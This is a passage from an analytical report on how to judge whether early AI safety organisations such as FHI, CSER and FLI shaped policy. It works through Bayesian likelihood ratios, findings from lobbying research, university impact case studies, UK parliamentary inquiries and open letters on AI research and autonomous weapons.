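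Collier warns against applying the labels rigidly, because the same document can be a straw in the wind or a smoking gun depending on what the researcher already knows. Fairfield and Charman would drop the labels altogether, because they see the strength of evidence as always a matter of degree, which the likelihood ratio expresses directly. In these terms, a hoop test is one where failure has a ratio close to zero. Suppose the probability that the ministry had the submission in time is 0.98 if the influence was real and 0.6 if it was not. Passing the test then has a ratio of only about 1.6, while failing it has a ratio of 0.02 ÷ 0.4, or 0.05. An assessor who initially put the probability of influence at 20% would move to 29% after a pass and to about 1% after a failure.

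### A worked example

The calculation uses odds, which are the probability of a claim divided by the probability of its rival. If *H* is the claim, *R* the rival and *E* the evidence, then

$$\frac{P(H\mid E)}{P(R\mid E)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(R)} \times \frac{P(E\mid H)}{P(E\mid R)}$$

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. For simplicity, the example assumes that the only rival explanation is that officials devised the reporting duty themselves.

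The assessor starts with a belief of 20% that the submission played a real part, which gives odds of 0.2 ÷ 0.8, or 0.25. The assessor then finds that the government's policy paper cites the submission. The probability of a citation was 0.8 if the influence was real, but still 0.5 if it was not, because such papers cite many submissions. The ratio of these probabilities is 1.6, which raises the odds to 0.4 and the belief to 0.4 ÷ 1.4, or about 29%. If the paper had not cited the submission, the ratio would have been 0.2 ÷ 0.5, or 0.4, and the belief would have fallen to about 9%. In this example, a missing citation would have changed the assessor's belief more than the citation did.

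Next, the assessor finds a distinctive sentence from the submission in the law. The probability of finding it was 0.3 if the influence was real, since drafters usually rewrite what they borrow, and 0.02 if it was not. The ratio of these probabilities is 15, so the odds that the influence was real rise from 0.4 to 6, which is a probability of 6 ÷ 7, or about 86%.

Most of that increase depends on the 0.02 chance that officials would have produced the sentence on their own. If the sentence is less distinctive than it looked and that chance was 0.10, the ratio is 3 and the belief reaches only 55%. The result also depends on the starting belief. An assessor who began at 5% and accepted both original ratios would finish at 56%.

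Fairfield and Charman recommend measuring the weight of evidence in decibels, calculated as ten times the base-10 logarithm of the ratio. They compare this scale with sound, where the smallest change people notice is about 3 decibels. The citation provides 2 decibels of evidence and the copied sentence about 12, well short of the 30 or so (a ratio of 1,000) that they suggest for decisive evidence.

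The 86% is also a belief about whether the submission contributed to the duty, not about its counterfactual influence. Without the submission, the government might have adopted a similar duty from somebody else a month later.

### Evidence that overlaps

An assessor can multiply 1.6 by 15 only if, whether or not the influence was real, the citation makes the copied sentence neither more nor less likely. In practice the two findings are probably connected. If officials never copy from a document without citing it, for example, the citation adds no evidence once the copied sentence has been found. The chance of finding both is then 0.3 if the influence was real and 0.02 if it was not, so the combined ratio is 15 instead of 24, and the final belief is 79% instead of 86%.

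The error is worse with testimony. Suppose three former officials each say that the submission was important, and each statement has a likelihood ratio of 3. Multiplying the ratios gives 27, which would raise a belief from 20% to 87%. But if all three officials are repeating the same newspaper article, their statements count as one piece of evidence with a ratio of 3, and the belief should rise only to 43%.

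The correct rule is to judge each new piece of evidence given everything already counted:

$$\frac{P(E_1,E_2\mid H)}{P(E_1,E_2\mid R)}=\frac{P(E_1\mid H)}{P(E_1\mid R)}\times\frac{P(E_2\mid E_1,H)}{P(E_2\mid E_1,R)}$$

Fairfield and Charman give the example of a researcher who hears a story from an informant in December and then finds the same story in a newspaper from May. The interview can't have affected the article, but the informant may have read the article, so the two may not be independent. They suggest treating similar statements from similar sources as a single piece of evidence. This matters a great deal for early work on AI because the main organisations shared staff and funders, so praise for FHI from someone at CSER is not really an outside opinion.

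No one can measure these probabilities precisely. Fairfield and Charman admit that the numbers are partly arbitrary and think they are mainly useful for finding where people disagree. *Understanding Bayesianism* defends the approach against political scientists who doubt that its benefits outweigh its drawbacks. One practical benefit for AI policy is that two assessors who put the chance of coincidence at 2% and 10% can search older documents for the sentence instead of arguing about "influence" in general.

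### What research on lobbying has found

Political scientists have spent decades trying to measure influence, with mixed success. Dür compares three methods.

Process tracing tends to underestimate influence, because researchers can conclude that there was none when they simply lack a document showing it. It also lacks an agreed standard for what counts as influential. In one case that Dür describes, an oil-shipping forum avoided the European compensation fund it had opposed, but the researcher judged the forum not particularly influential because it had affected only technical questions. Someone who dismissed a compute threshold as a technical detail could make the same mistake.

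Another method is to ask people who they think had influence. This captures every channel, including private ones, but it measures reputation for influence. When Dür and a colleague surveyed groups that lobbied on European trade policy, charities and business lobbyists each complained of the other's power.

The remaining method, which Dür calls preference attainment, compares what each group wanted with what it got. It can detect secret lobbying, since the effects should show up in the outcome. But it tends to overestimate influence, because a group can get what it wanted by luck. Many claims about early AI safety work are informal versions of this method, in which someone notices that a law resembles an old recommendation. Dür recommends combining methods that have opposite errors, although the researcher must still decide what to do when the results conflict.

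Klüver measured preference attainment across 56 European legislative proposals and 2,696 interest groups that had sent comments to the Commission. A program called Wordfish used word frequencies to place every text on a single line running from one side of the dispute to the other. Klüver counted a group as successful if the policy moved closer to its position between the Commission's preliminary draft and either the official proposal or the final law. As a check, Klüver asked groups to name their allies and opponents, and their answers showed that Wordfish had placed about 80% of 347 groups correctly. Groups were more successful when the whole coalition on their side supplied more information, which Klüver measured by the length of their submissions.

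Klüver is careful to call the result success, not influence. In one debate all 42 groups counted as successful, and it is hard to believe that they all influenced the Commission. The study also starts from the preliminary draft, so it can't detect any earlier influence. Most of the early work on AI came years before any draft existed, so this method would miss it.

*Measuring Lobbying Success Spatially* (2014) finds that estimates of success also depend on whether researchers take account of what would happen if no decision were made. An AI company that wanted no law and got a weak one did worse than if no law had passed, but better than if a strict draft had passed. Measuring the distance between a group's demands and the final policy can also understate the influence of groups with extreme demands. A group that asks for a worldwide ban and gets a reporting requirement ends up far from its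 goal, even if it moved the policy further than anyone else did.

Baumgartner and colleagues addressed a different problem, which is that researchers tend to study only famous campaigns. They drew organisations at random from American lobbying disclosures, giving more weight to the most active, and asked a lobbyist at each one which federal issue they had dealt with most recently. This produced 98 issues, with 214 sides and 2,221 advocates. The researchers interviewed more than 300 people and followed the issues for about four years. Little happened on most of them. Defending the existing policy was among the best predictors of success. According to the publisher's summary of *Lobbying and Policy Change*, 60% of campaigns failed to change policy, and resources explained less than 5% of the difference between success and failure.

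A writer at the Progressive Policy Institute (PPI), a Washington think tank, thought 40% an "astonishing success rate", given how hard it is to get anything done in Washington. But it can't serve as the starting probability for a single submission, because there were about 23 advocates per issue, and many of them could claim a part in any policy change. The 20% in the worked example therefore looks generous. Early advocates of AI rules were also asking for change, which is harder than defending the status quo. On the other hand, four years is a short time for field-building.

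European results are a little more encouraging for charities. *Contrary to popular opinion business actors are less successful than citizen groups* (Dür, Bernhagen and Marshall, 2015) covers 1,043 advocates active on 112 issues in 70 legislative proposals. Citizen groups got what they wanted more often than business did. This is useful evidence against the assumption that the side with more money always wins, but a group that wanted what the Commission already favoured would do well on this measure regardless of what it did.

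### Contribution analysis and its limits

Professional evaluators face the same difficulty with government programmes that have no comparison group. John Mayne, who worked at Canada's national audit office, proposed a method for such cases, called contribution analysis, around 2000. The evaluator first sets out how the programme should have produced its result, the assumptions at each step, and other possible causes. The evaluator then uses existing evidence to write an account of the programme's contribution, collects more evidence on the account's weakest points, and revises it.

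Mayne intended contribution analysis to produce a conclusion that a reasonable person would accept, not proof. It suits policy work because it allows for several causes and requires the evaluator to write down the steps that advocates tend to skip. However, a persuasive account of almost any report's influence is easy to write, especially for whoever wrote it. Process tracing helps correct for this because the evaluator considers, at each step, how likely the same evidence would have been if the account were wrong. Neither method gives the size of a counterfactual effect.

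Teles and Schmitt doubt that any standard procedure can evaluate advocacy, because luck affects the results and a tactic that works once may fail the next time, when opponents have learned from it. They regard evaluation as a craft that relies on experience and political judgement. Instead of scoring each campaign, they would have funders assess whole organisations by how well they adapt and how much other people in politics respect them.

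They are probably right about funding decisions, which depend on how well an organisation will do in future. Their advice is less helpful for deciding whether a 2018 report led to a clause in a 2024 law. Respect among peers is also a form of reputation, with the faults that Dür describes, and in early AI safety few of the peers were independent of one another. An organisation's own measures can be loose. *Pathways to Linking Science and Policy in the Field of Global Risk*, CSER's guide to policy engagement by Rios Rojas, Richards and Rhodes, lists indicators of policy impact that range from gaining new skills to creating a bill in Parliament.

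### A ladder for comparing cases

The common scale below ranks results from weakest to strongest, which helps to distinguish a new skill from a new law.

| Rung | What has happened | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Officials received the work or met its authors | Whether it persuaded anyone |
| Citation | An official document refers to the work | Whether the reference affected a decision |
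| Adopted recommendation | A government does what the work proposed | Whether other people had proposed the same thing |
| Adopted wording | An official text contains distinctive language from the work | Whether both came from an older source, and whether the language matters |
| Binding rule | The recommendation or wording has legal force | Whether the rule would have existed anyway |
| Rule still in force | The rule applies on the date of the assessment | Whether anyone enforces it |

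An idea can skip rungs. A minister may adopt a recommendation after a private conversation without citing it, and a voluntary agreement may contain borrowed wording that never becomes law. Adopted wording ranks above an adopted recommendation because it is stronger evidence of where a policy came from, although a recommendation that the government puts in its own words may matter more in practice.

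The ladder shows how far an idea got, so each entry also needs a separate judgement of how likely it is that the early work was responsible. A binding rule with a 10% chance of having come from a 2018 report is a very different achievement from a citation that certainly came from it, and averaging the two would hide the difference. Each entry should be dated as well, because an idea's place on the ladder can change. The compute threshold in Executive Order 14110 was a binding rule in 2024 but not in 2026.

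An assessment should record field-building separately from policy changes, with its own evidence. A new research centre, a trained adviser or a topic that officials no longer dismiss can exist for years before any government adopts a policy.

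## Evidence to the British Parliament and the universities' impact claims

Between 2016 and 2018, researchers from FHI, CSER and the Leverhulme Centre gave evidence to committees and informal groups in the British Parliament. Oxford and Cambridge later told the national assessors of university research that this evidence had changed policy. These claims are easier to check than most others about early AI safety policy work, because for each one the universities had to name an outcome and list documents to support it.

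### How a university claims impact

The claims take the form of impact case studies for the Research Excellence Framework (REF). REF 2021, the most recent round, defined impact as an "effect on, change or benefit to" something outside academia, such as the economy, public policy or health. A case study is at most five pages long. The template suggests about 750 words on the impact itself and no more than ten sources to corroborate it. Each unit that a university entered, roughly equivalent to a department, had to supply at least two case studies, and larger units had to supply more. Universities submitted 6,781 case studies in all. Stevenson, Grant and colleagues (2023) found in *Data enhancement and analysis of the REF 2021 Impact Case Studies* that governments and policymakers were among the five most common beneficiaries, so universities commonly claim to have influenced policy.

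Panels of academics and people who use research in their work give each case study up to four stars, based on its reach (how widely the effect spread) and significance (how much difference it made). In 2021 impact made up a quarter of each unit's result, and the funding bodies use these results to share out research money. The funding bodies don't publish grades for individual case studies, so nobody outside the panels knows whether the assessors believed a particular claim.

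The case study format favours visible successes, because a university picks a handful of cases from years of research and leaves out submissions that a committee ignored. Under the definition of impact, the university must show that its research contributed to an outcome. It does not have to show that the outcome would have been different without the research, or say how much other people contributed. Oxford's case study on AI and two from Cambridge all went to the philosophy panel, which could in principle have given both universities full marks for the same event.

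The 2021 round counted impact only up to 31 December 2020, so universities could not claim any later policy in these documents. By then an idea had often got no further than a committee's recommendation, and a university could end its account there without mentioning what the government did next.

Even so, the standard of proof had risen since the previous round. In its REF 2014 case study, *Predicting and Understanding Risks to Our Future Life*, the University of Oxford claimed that Bostrom's work on existential risk had "considerable impact on policy". Most of the support was a list of bodies he had advised, including an insurer and an arms manufacturer, followed by lectures and interviews. The only written testimony came from a BBC journalist. This is evidence of access, which is the weakest kind of evidence for impact. By 2021 Oxford was citing numbered paragraphs in parliamentary reports,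 which anyone can look up.

### One recommendation, two universities

The Commons Science and Technology Committee, a cross-party group of MPs, opened an inquiry into robotics and AI in March 2016 and published its report that October. It recommended "a standing Commission on Artificial Intelligence" at the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science. The commission would draw up principles for developing and using AI and advise the government on any regulation needed to limit its progress.

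Two universities claim some credit for the recommendation. The University of Oxford's *AI* claims that testimony by Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at FHI, "informed" it. The University of Cambridge's *Artificial Intelligence governance, ethics, and foresight* claims that the committee "agreed with Price's suggestion of a governance body". Huw Price is the philosopher who co-founded CSER and was the first director of the Leverhulme Centre. Both universities cite paragraphs 65 and 73 of the committee's report.

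In paragraph 65 of the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Robotics and artificial intelligence*, the MPs quote Cotton-Barratt on the strength of British research into these questions. They attribute the idea of a "Warnock-Style" commission, named after Mary Warnock's inquiry into the ethics of IVF in the early 1980s, to written evidence submitted jointly by FHI, CSER, FLI and the Global Priorities Project. The recommendation is in paragraph 73, where the MPs credit nobody. They don't name Price in either paragraph.

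Cotton-Barratt's spoken evidence does not fit Oxford's claim well. The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2016) is the transcript of a session on 24 May 2016, two months after the date Oxford gives. Matt Warman, an MP on the committee, said the government was about to set up a council on data science ethics and asked whether AI needed one too. Cotton-Barratt replied that data ethics "may be about the right level" for now, and that the question might need another look in a few years. In the previous answer, Cotton-Barratt had admitted not knowing the best process for drawing up rules. This testimony alone would have given MPs little reason to recommend a separate commission on AI.

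The testimony did influence another part of the report. Cotton-Barratt had told the MPs that Britain was "world-leading" on these questions and had "the intellectual leadership". The MPs' conclusions call the country "world-leading when it comes to considering the implications of AI" and well placed to provide "global intellectual leadership". That is close to adopted wording, which ranks fairly high on the ladder. But the wording compliments British researchers and doesn't commit anyone to action.

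Oxford's case would have been stronger if it had relied on the written evidence. In October 2016, years before the university submitted its case study, the Oxford Martin School (2016), which housed FHI, reported that FHI had proposed a standing body of AI researchers, social scientists, ethicists, industry representatives and ministries. FHI had also asked industry and government to create regulatory bodies. The MPs recommended an advisory body but no regulator, because they thought it "too soon" for sector-wide rules.

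Price also made a concrete proposal in *The Future of Artificial Intelligence*, asking the committee in April 2016 to recommend "a standing body" under the Government Chief Scientific Adviser. Price wanted it to focus explicitly on long-term issues from the beginning, so that more immediate concerns could not push them aside. The committee's commission was also a standing one, but it was based elsewhere and had a broader brief, with no special duty to consider the long term. "Standing" is a common word in Westminster, so the shared wording is very weak evidence that Price influenced the committee.

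### Who else wanted a commission

Others had the same idea, at least one of them earlier. Geoff Mulgan, the head of the innovation foundation Nesta, called for a Machine Intelligence Commission in a talk at the Turing Institute in February 2016, a month before the inquiry opened. In *A machine intelligence commission for the UK*, he also drew lessons from the regulation of fertility treatment. The MPs mention his proposal straight after the joint submission, and in a footnote they credit the think tank Future Advocacy with also suggesting a Warnock-style commission. At the hearing in May, the computer scientist Nick Jennings, from a Royal Society working group, praised Warnock's commission and the fertility authority that followed it as a good model.

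The MPs had also made a similar recommendation in an earlier report on big data, which called for a Council of Data Ethics. The government had agreed and was setting up the council within the Turing Institute, so a commission on AI at the same institute was a natural next step.

Opponents of early regulation also claimed some influence. In *UK must take leadership in AI development and implementation* (2016), techUK, the trade association for technology companies, welcomed a report that drew on points from its own submission, which had warned against over-regulation.

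If any one of the four proposals (the joint submission, Price's, Future Advocacy's or Nesta's) would have been enough to produce the recommendation, none had any counterfactual influence on its own. The Shapley value would then give each a quarter of the credit, so the joint submission and Price's would together get half. But Price had coordinated that submission with a colleague at CSER, which also signed the joint one, so it makes more sense to count the two as a single actor with a third of the credit. That share would fall to a quarter if the committee's own precedent would also have been enough.

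FHI and CSER probably made a small contribution to the MPs' recommendation. The MPs had more than 70 numbered submissions to choose from, and they named the joint submission in the discussion leading up to the recommendation. But they would probably have recommended something similar without FHI and CSER.

### From the commission to the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation

Persuading a committee to recommend something is much easier than persuading a government to do it. Tech Monitor reported that the Turing Institute wrote to the committee within days, offering to take a leading role. But the prime minister, Theresa May, seems to have noticed other things in the report. In a November 2016 letter (10 Downing Street, 2016), she summarised it as a case for a government strategy, with more coordination and better scientific skills.

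The government's formal response came out on 16 January 2017, according to UK Parliament's *Robotics and artificial intelligence inquiry*. The Royal Society (2017) welcomed a "signal" that ministers would draw on expertise to find the best principles and regulation. No commission on AI was set up at the Turing Institute.

By then, separate work that could lead to a new body had already begun. On the day the committee's report came out, the Royal Society (2016) had announced that it and the British Academy were reviewing how Britain should govern data and machine learning. In June 2017 the two academies called for a new body to oversee data governance, and the Conservative manifesto that year promised a commission on data use and ethics. Ministers announced the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation in November 2017.

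Nesta made the boldest claim to have brought about the new Centre, saying in July 2018 that the government was implementing Nesta's 2016 proposal by creating it. Cambridge was more careful, and admitted that the Leverhulme Centre was "one of many organisations lobbying" for such a body. It also cited the Leverhulme Centre's written evidence to a House of Lords inquiry. That inquiry can't have led to the government's decision, since a minister's chronology in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Select Committee Report)* (2018) puts the Lords report in April 2018, five months after the government announced the new Centre.

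Cambridge's best evidence is a statement from Cora Govett, a deputy director in the government department that set up the new Centre. Govett credits the Leverhulme Centre, and especially its executive director, Stephen Cave, with "critical help" in establishing the need for the new Centre. Govett adds that Cave "heavily shaped" the new Centre's early programme of work, and mentions roundtables and a discussion paper on "targeting".

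The statement calls for the usual caution about testimony in a REF case study, but Govett's own team did the work, and the details are specific enough for others to check. It is good evidence that Cave affected what the new Centre did first, but much weaker evidence that no such centre would have existed without the Leverhulme Centre, because Nesta, the academies and the governing party were also pressing for something similar.

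The early programme also had little to do with Price's concerns. Its work on "targeting" dealt with the use of people's data to decide what they see online. According to WiredGov's *Government's response to the Lords Select Committee AI report*, the government expected the Centre to advise on data ethics and help design frameworks for sharing data. Price had wanted an explicit long-term focus so that near-term concerns would not crowd out long-term ones. Ministers did not give the Centre that focus, and near-term concerns took up its programme.

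The Centre did not last long as a source of independent advice. The government disbanded the Centre's advisory board in September 2023. In February 2024 it renamed the Centre the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, a team inside the science department that helps organisations to use AI responsibly.

Very little of this seems to have reached the AI Safety Institute, which came out of the separate taskforce and tests models, whereas the MPs had wanted a body to draw up principles and give advice. If the 2016 recommendation had led to the institute, the connection should run through the Centre. But Neil Lawrence, the Centre's interim chair, wrote to the responsible minister to support the government's plan to rely on existing regulators. He also warned against "simplistic narratives around existential threats", arguing against the main reason for having such an institute.

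An indirect effect is still possible. Officials who had spent five years on the ethics of AI may have found AI safety easier to take on, and the roundtables gave Cambridge researchers contacts in government. But the gain would be in networks, and the committee's report is not evidence for it.

### The Lords inquiry

The House of Lords appointed its own Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence in 2017. Bostrom gave evidence that October, and the committee's *Collated Oral Evidence Volume* lists the session as a joint one with two computer scientists, Wendy Hall and Michael Wooldridge. FHI, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) and the Leverhulme Centre also sent written evidence. CSER acknowledges that its staff contributed to the Leverhulme submission and that a Leverhulme researcher contributed to CSER's, so the two submissions are not really independent.

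Oxford claims influence on two of the committee's recommendations. One was to fund more PhD places in AI and machine learning. It is hard to see this as a safety aim, since most of the extra researchers would probably have worked on making AI more capable, which some people at FHI might have counted as a harm. Hall is also a more likely source than Bostrom. Hall and Jérôme Pesenti had led a review of the AI industry for the government, which came out in the same month as the hearing and recommended 200 more PhD places. Oxford writes that the committee's recommendation came "following testimony from Bostrom", which is true but does not show that his testimony led to it.

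The other recommendation was that universities and research councils should insist that applicants for AI funding show awareness of how their research might be misused. This is closer to FHI's concerns, and it would have required something new of researchers. According to *Existential Risk*, the University of Cambridge's case study on CSER, the Lords cited the 2018 malicious-use report that FHI and CSER had written with others. However, concern about misuse is common in research ethics and does not depend on any view about AI escaping human control. Oxford offers no evidence that any funder changed its rules.

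The Lords report had many other possible sources, since by 2018 many groups were trying to influence British AI policy. *AI in the UK*, the Lords report, surveys five recent British documents, including the Commons report, the academies' work on data and the government's industrial strategy.

Oxford's remaining parliamentary claim concerns an all-party parliamentary group, an informal group of MPs and peers with a shared interest and no official powers. The group on AI quoted Allan Dafoe as saying that AI was both a national and an international issue, and recommended applying "both a national and international lens" to it. The quotation makes it almost certain that Dafoe contributed, but the group could have got such mild advice from nearly anyone.

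### Grading the other claims

The universities list very different kinds of support for their other claims. In the table, "Leverhulme" and "CSER" are the two Cambridge case studies.

| Claim | Case study | Listed support | What the support establishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helped to turn the funder Open Philanthropy towards AI risk | Oxford | The funder's published accounts from 2015 and 2016, and a later email | A real contribution to field-building |
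| Shaped the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation | Leverhulme | Statement from a responsible official | A real contribution to its early work |
| Shaped the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body on data and AI | Leverhulme | Statement from the head of the foundation that created it | A real contribution, but outside government |
| Helped officials in Singapore with a new system of AI governance | Leverhulme | Statement from the prime minister's office | Useful advice, but not a part in the 2019 governance framework |
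| Inspired Finland's government to commission a report on existential risk | CSER | Statement from a Finnish professor | An outsider's opinion of why a government acted |
| Had "a significant influence" on the European Commission's AI White Paper | CSER | A copy of the advice submitted | That the Commission could have read it |

The best-supported claim in the table concerns a funder, Open Philanthropy, rather than government. Open Philanthropy recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in a 2015 report on AI risk, and a year later its chief executive named the book as one reason for a change of mind. Neither document was written as a favour to a university, and both came before Open Philanthropy's large grants to FHI. By 2020 the funder had committed about $115 million to work on risks from advanced AI, and this money paid for much of the later work. The book influenced this funding, though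 how much is uncertain.

The evidence is weakest for CSER's influence on the White Paper, in which the Commission set out its plans for AI regulation in February 2020. The University of Cambridge attributes this influence to two written submissions and extensive discussions with the Commission's expert group. Copies of the submissions prove only that CSER offered its views. To show that the influence was "significant", the university needed a passage that had changed between drafts, or an official who remembered the advice. The dates of the submissions would also help, because the White Paper opened a public consultation, and a response to that consultation would have come too late to influence the paper itself. The claim may still be true, but the listed evidence makes it only slightly more probable.

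Some claims have no support. In the summary of the Leverhulme case study, the University of Cambridge lists contributions to strategies of the American government and the European Union. The detailed section covers Singapore, the United Nations and the Vatican, but describes no American or EU strategy.

Universities can also omit the evidence for a claim when they repeat it. The University of Cambridge's *Existential risk*, a summary for the public, says CSER's work "has led" governments worldwide to pay more attention to existential risk and introduce measures to reduce it. The page does not indicate which of these effects are supported by an official's statement and which by a copy of CSER's own letter.

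### A parliamentary group for future generations

CSER has a much stronger claim to credit for the All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations. In a 2018 paper in the journal *Futures*, Natalie Jones, then a Cambridge PhD student, and others recommended such a group. CSER researchers set it up with MPs and peers and ran its secretariat for the first year. The group's coordinator says it "would not exist" without CSER's research.

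The coordinator is not a neutral source, but the claim doesn't rest on the coordinator's word alone, because the founders came from CSER. The REF rewards impact that comes from research, and it is less clear that research led to the group. APPG for Future Generations' *Long Term Artificial Intelligence Risks* describes a meeting on 19 July 2017 at which Bostrom and CSER's Shahar Avin discussed how to make AI safe. This was the second meeting in a series, and the paper had not yet appeared. An early draft may have inspired the group, or people who already wanted a group may have written the paper to make the case for it.

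The commission on AI was a substantial proposal, but MPs would probably have made it anyway. The group, by contrast, would almost certainly not have existed without CSER, though it had no power to decide anything. It held five events on technological risk, opened an inquiry into long-term thinking in government and advised some civil servants. Groups of this kind also lapse at every general election unless members form them again.

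Its most ambitious project was a Future Generations Bill, which would have required public bodies to consider the interests of people not yet born. AI was only one of many subjects the duty might have covered. John Bird, a member of the House of Lords and co-founder of the magazine *The Big Issue*, led the campaign and became the group's co-chair in 2019. He introduced the bill in the Lords more than once, but it never became law. Bird confirmed to Cambridge that neither the campaign nor the draft bill would have existed without CSER's work, and CSER researchers advised on the drafting. He was well placed to know, but Wales had passed a law on the well-being of future generations in 2015, so a model was available without any help from Cambridge.

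## Open letters and statements of principle

While Oxford and Cambridge researchers took their case to committees and ministers, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) more often asked large numbers of AI researchers to sign statements. The main ones before 2020 were two letters in 2015, one about research and one about weapons, and the Asilomar AI Principles of 2017. Signatures are public, so it is easy to establish who supported each statement, but it is much harder to find a government that acted because of one.

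### The research letter and Musk's money

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) held its first conference in Puerto Rico from 2 to 5 January 2015, according to its *January 2015 newsletter*. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) wrote a month later that Jaan Tallinn had helped pay for the conference and that it had produced a list of research priorities. FLI then published an open letter supporting those priorities, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*. The signatories did not ask governments to do anything, but recommended more research on making AI systems "do what we want them to do", in fields from computer security to economics and law.

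The letter had just over 70 signatories on 11 January, according to CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), and eventually more than 8,000. The signatories included all three founders of DeepMind, the heads of Nvidia and of Facebook's AI laboratory, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most influential researchers in machine learning. The list is impressive partly because signing committed nobody to very much. A researcher who thought talk of extinction was nonsense could still want AI to be reliable. Yann LeCun, the head of Facebook's laboratory, signed and later became one of the best-known critics of the idea that AI threatens human survival. The signatures are therefore weak evidence that leading researchers shared FLI's worries in 2015.

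The money is much better evidence of an effect. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2015) reported that on 15 January Elon Musk, who had attended the conference and signed the letter, announced a gift of $10 million for the kind of research it recommended. FLI planned to give out about $6 million in the first round, and Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000. In *And the winners are*, FLI's co-founder Max Tegmark (2015) announced that 37 of the almost 300 teams that had applied would share about $7 million over three years.

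The average award was a little under $200,000, but the sizes varied widely. The Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil AI* mentions $1.5 million for a joint Oxford-Cambridge research centre and $136,000 for a study of how to keep AI weapons under human control. Grace (2015), in *New funding for AI Impacts*, reported a grant of $49,310 to AI Impacts, a small project that studies the future of AI. With another $8,700 from FHI, the project could pay one part-time researcher until September 2016. AI Impacts later ran large surveys in which AI researchers estimated the chance of human extinction, and journalists often quoted these surveys in 2023.

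This effort doesn't reach the lowest rung of the ladder, because FLI sought nothing from officials. It belongs in the separate record of field-building, where the evidence is strong. The conference, letter, gift and awards all came within six months, and each left a public record with names and amounts. The funders overlapped with the recipients' circle, which makes their praise less independent but doesn't weaken the evidence that they paid.

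The counterfactual influence is less certain. Musk was already an adviser to CSER when the letter came out, so he might well have paid for AI safety research even if he had not gone to Puerto Rico. In December 2015 he helped to found OpenAI, which shows that he could act on his concern in other ways, including one that sped up AI development. FLI may therefore have mainly changed where the money went, which was to dozens of academic teams instead of a single laboratory.

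FLI also gave Open Philanthropy some early experience of the field. According to GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant*, Open Philanthropy worked closely with FLI while the proposals were coming in and under review. This was a year before Open Philanthropy made AI safety a focus area. The contribution was probably small, since Open Philanthropy was already reading Bostrom and looking into AI risk itself.

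If the reviewers' scores still exist, comparing teams that narrowly won grants with teams that narrowly lost would be a good test of what the grants achieved. Researchers have made the same kind of comparison between American towns where conservation votes narrowly passed or failed. If the losing teams did just as much safety work afterward, the grants mostly paid for research that would have happened anyway.

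### Autonomous weapons

FLI's next letter did ask for a change in policy. At a conference in Buenos Aires on 28 July 2015, Stuart Russell and Toby Walsh, an Australian computer scientist, presented the letter, which called for a ban on weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. Tegmark (2015) wrote in *Open letter on AI weapons* that FLI had "helped organize" it. Walsh told Communications of the ACM (2015) that the purpose was to "help move the UN talks along". The page for FLI's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) now shows 34,378 signatures, most of them from people outside AI and robotics.

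Other people had already started the talks that the open letters could help move along. Experts worried about military robots founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control in 2009. In October 2012 it joined Human Rights Watch and five other organisations to set up the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, according to the campaign's *First year of campaigning*. Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer who reported to the UN on unlawful killings, called for a moratorium in 2013, as the British charity UNA-UK noted that autumn. Human Rights Watch (2014) recalled that many governments first spoke on the subject at the General Assembly in October 2013.

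On 15 November 2013, states belonging to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particularly cruel or indiscriminate weapons, agreed to hold their first meeting on autonomous weapons. Max Tegmark and others founded the Future of Life Institute (FLI) in 2014, so FLI could not have put these weapons on the UN's agenda. Its letters could have affected only how long the talks lasted and what came out of them.

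AI researchers didn't need the letter to speak to the governments either. Russell and Heather Roff, an American specialist in the ethics of war, had both done so in April 2015, three months before they signed the letter, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Artificial intelligence experts call for ban* (2015).

One borrowed phrase suggests influence in the opposite direction. The signatories wanted to ban offensive weapons "beyond meaningful human control". The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Nations agree to take on killer robots!* (2013) had used the phrase "meaningful human control" twenty months earlier. An assessor who found the phrase in a treaty and searched only FLI's publications would credit the wrong organisation.

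FLI and Russell next made *Slaughterbots*, a short fictional film in which cheap armed drones hunt down their victims. Russell presented it in Geneva in November 2017 at an event hosted by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (Cussins, 2017, *AI Researchers Create Video to Call for Autonomous Weapons Ban at UN*). A new group of government experts on autonomous weapons was holding its first meeting that week. The next week, states decided that the group should meet for another ten days in 2018. But the Campaign's *Report on Activities* (2018) traces the decision to a recommendation from the experts, under a mandate that states had already agreed. Millions of people watched the film online, so it may have changed public opinion, but its timing is only weak evidence that it influenced governments.

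The best official trace of the 2015 letter is a European Parliament resolution from September 2018 that called for a binding international ban on autonomous weapons. *European Parliament Passes Resolution on Autonomous Weapons* (2018), from CHAI, Russell's own research centre at Berkeley, quotes a clause citing the letter, another letter from 116 company founders in August 2017, and a later pledge by technology companies and individuals. This puts the 2015 letter on the citation rung, with no doubt about the source.

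It is much less clear that the citation mattered. In the European Parliament (2018) motion, the letters come at the end of a series of references that includes an EU statement to the Geneva experts, an advisory committee's opinion and submissions by governments. The University of Pretoria's *UP Law research underpins resolution by European Parliament to ban killer robots* (2018) credits the same resolution to Heyns, one of its law professors. The Greens sponsored the resolution, which passed by 566 votes to 47, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Heed the European Parliament's Call*. With a majority that large, it would almost certainly have passed without the letter. In any case, the European Parliament can't oblige governments to negotiate a treaty.

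The UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on the subject, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, in December 2023. In the preamble, states express concern about an arms race, a lower threshold for conflict and the spread of weapons to groups outside government control, all of which the signatories of the 2015 letter had raised. But the same worries come up in arguments about many weapons, and Heyns had warned in 2013 that robots might make it easier for states to go to war, so the overlap adds very little to the case for FLI's influence. States also thank the Red Cross, civil society, academia and industry in general terms and name several conferences that governments had hosted, but they mention neither FLI nor any letter.

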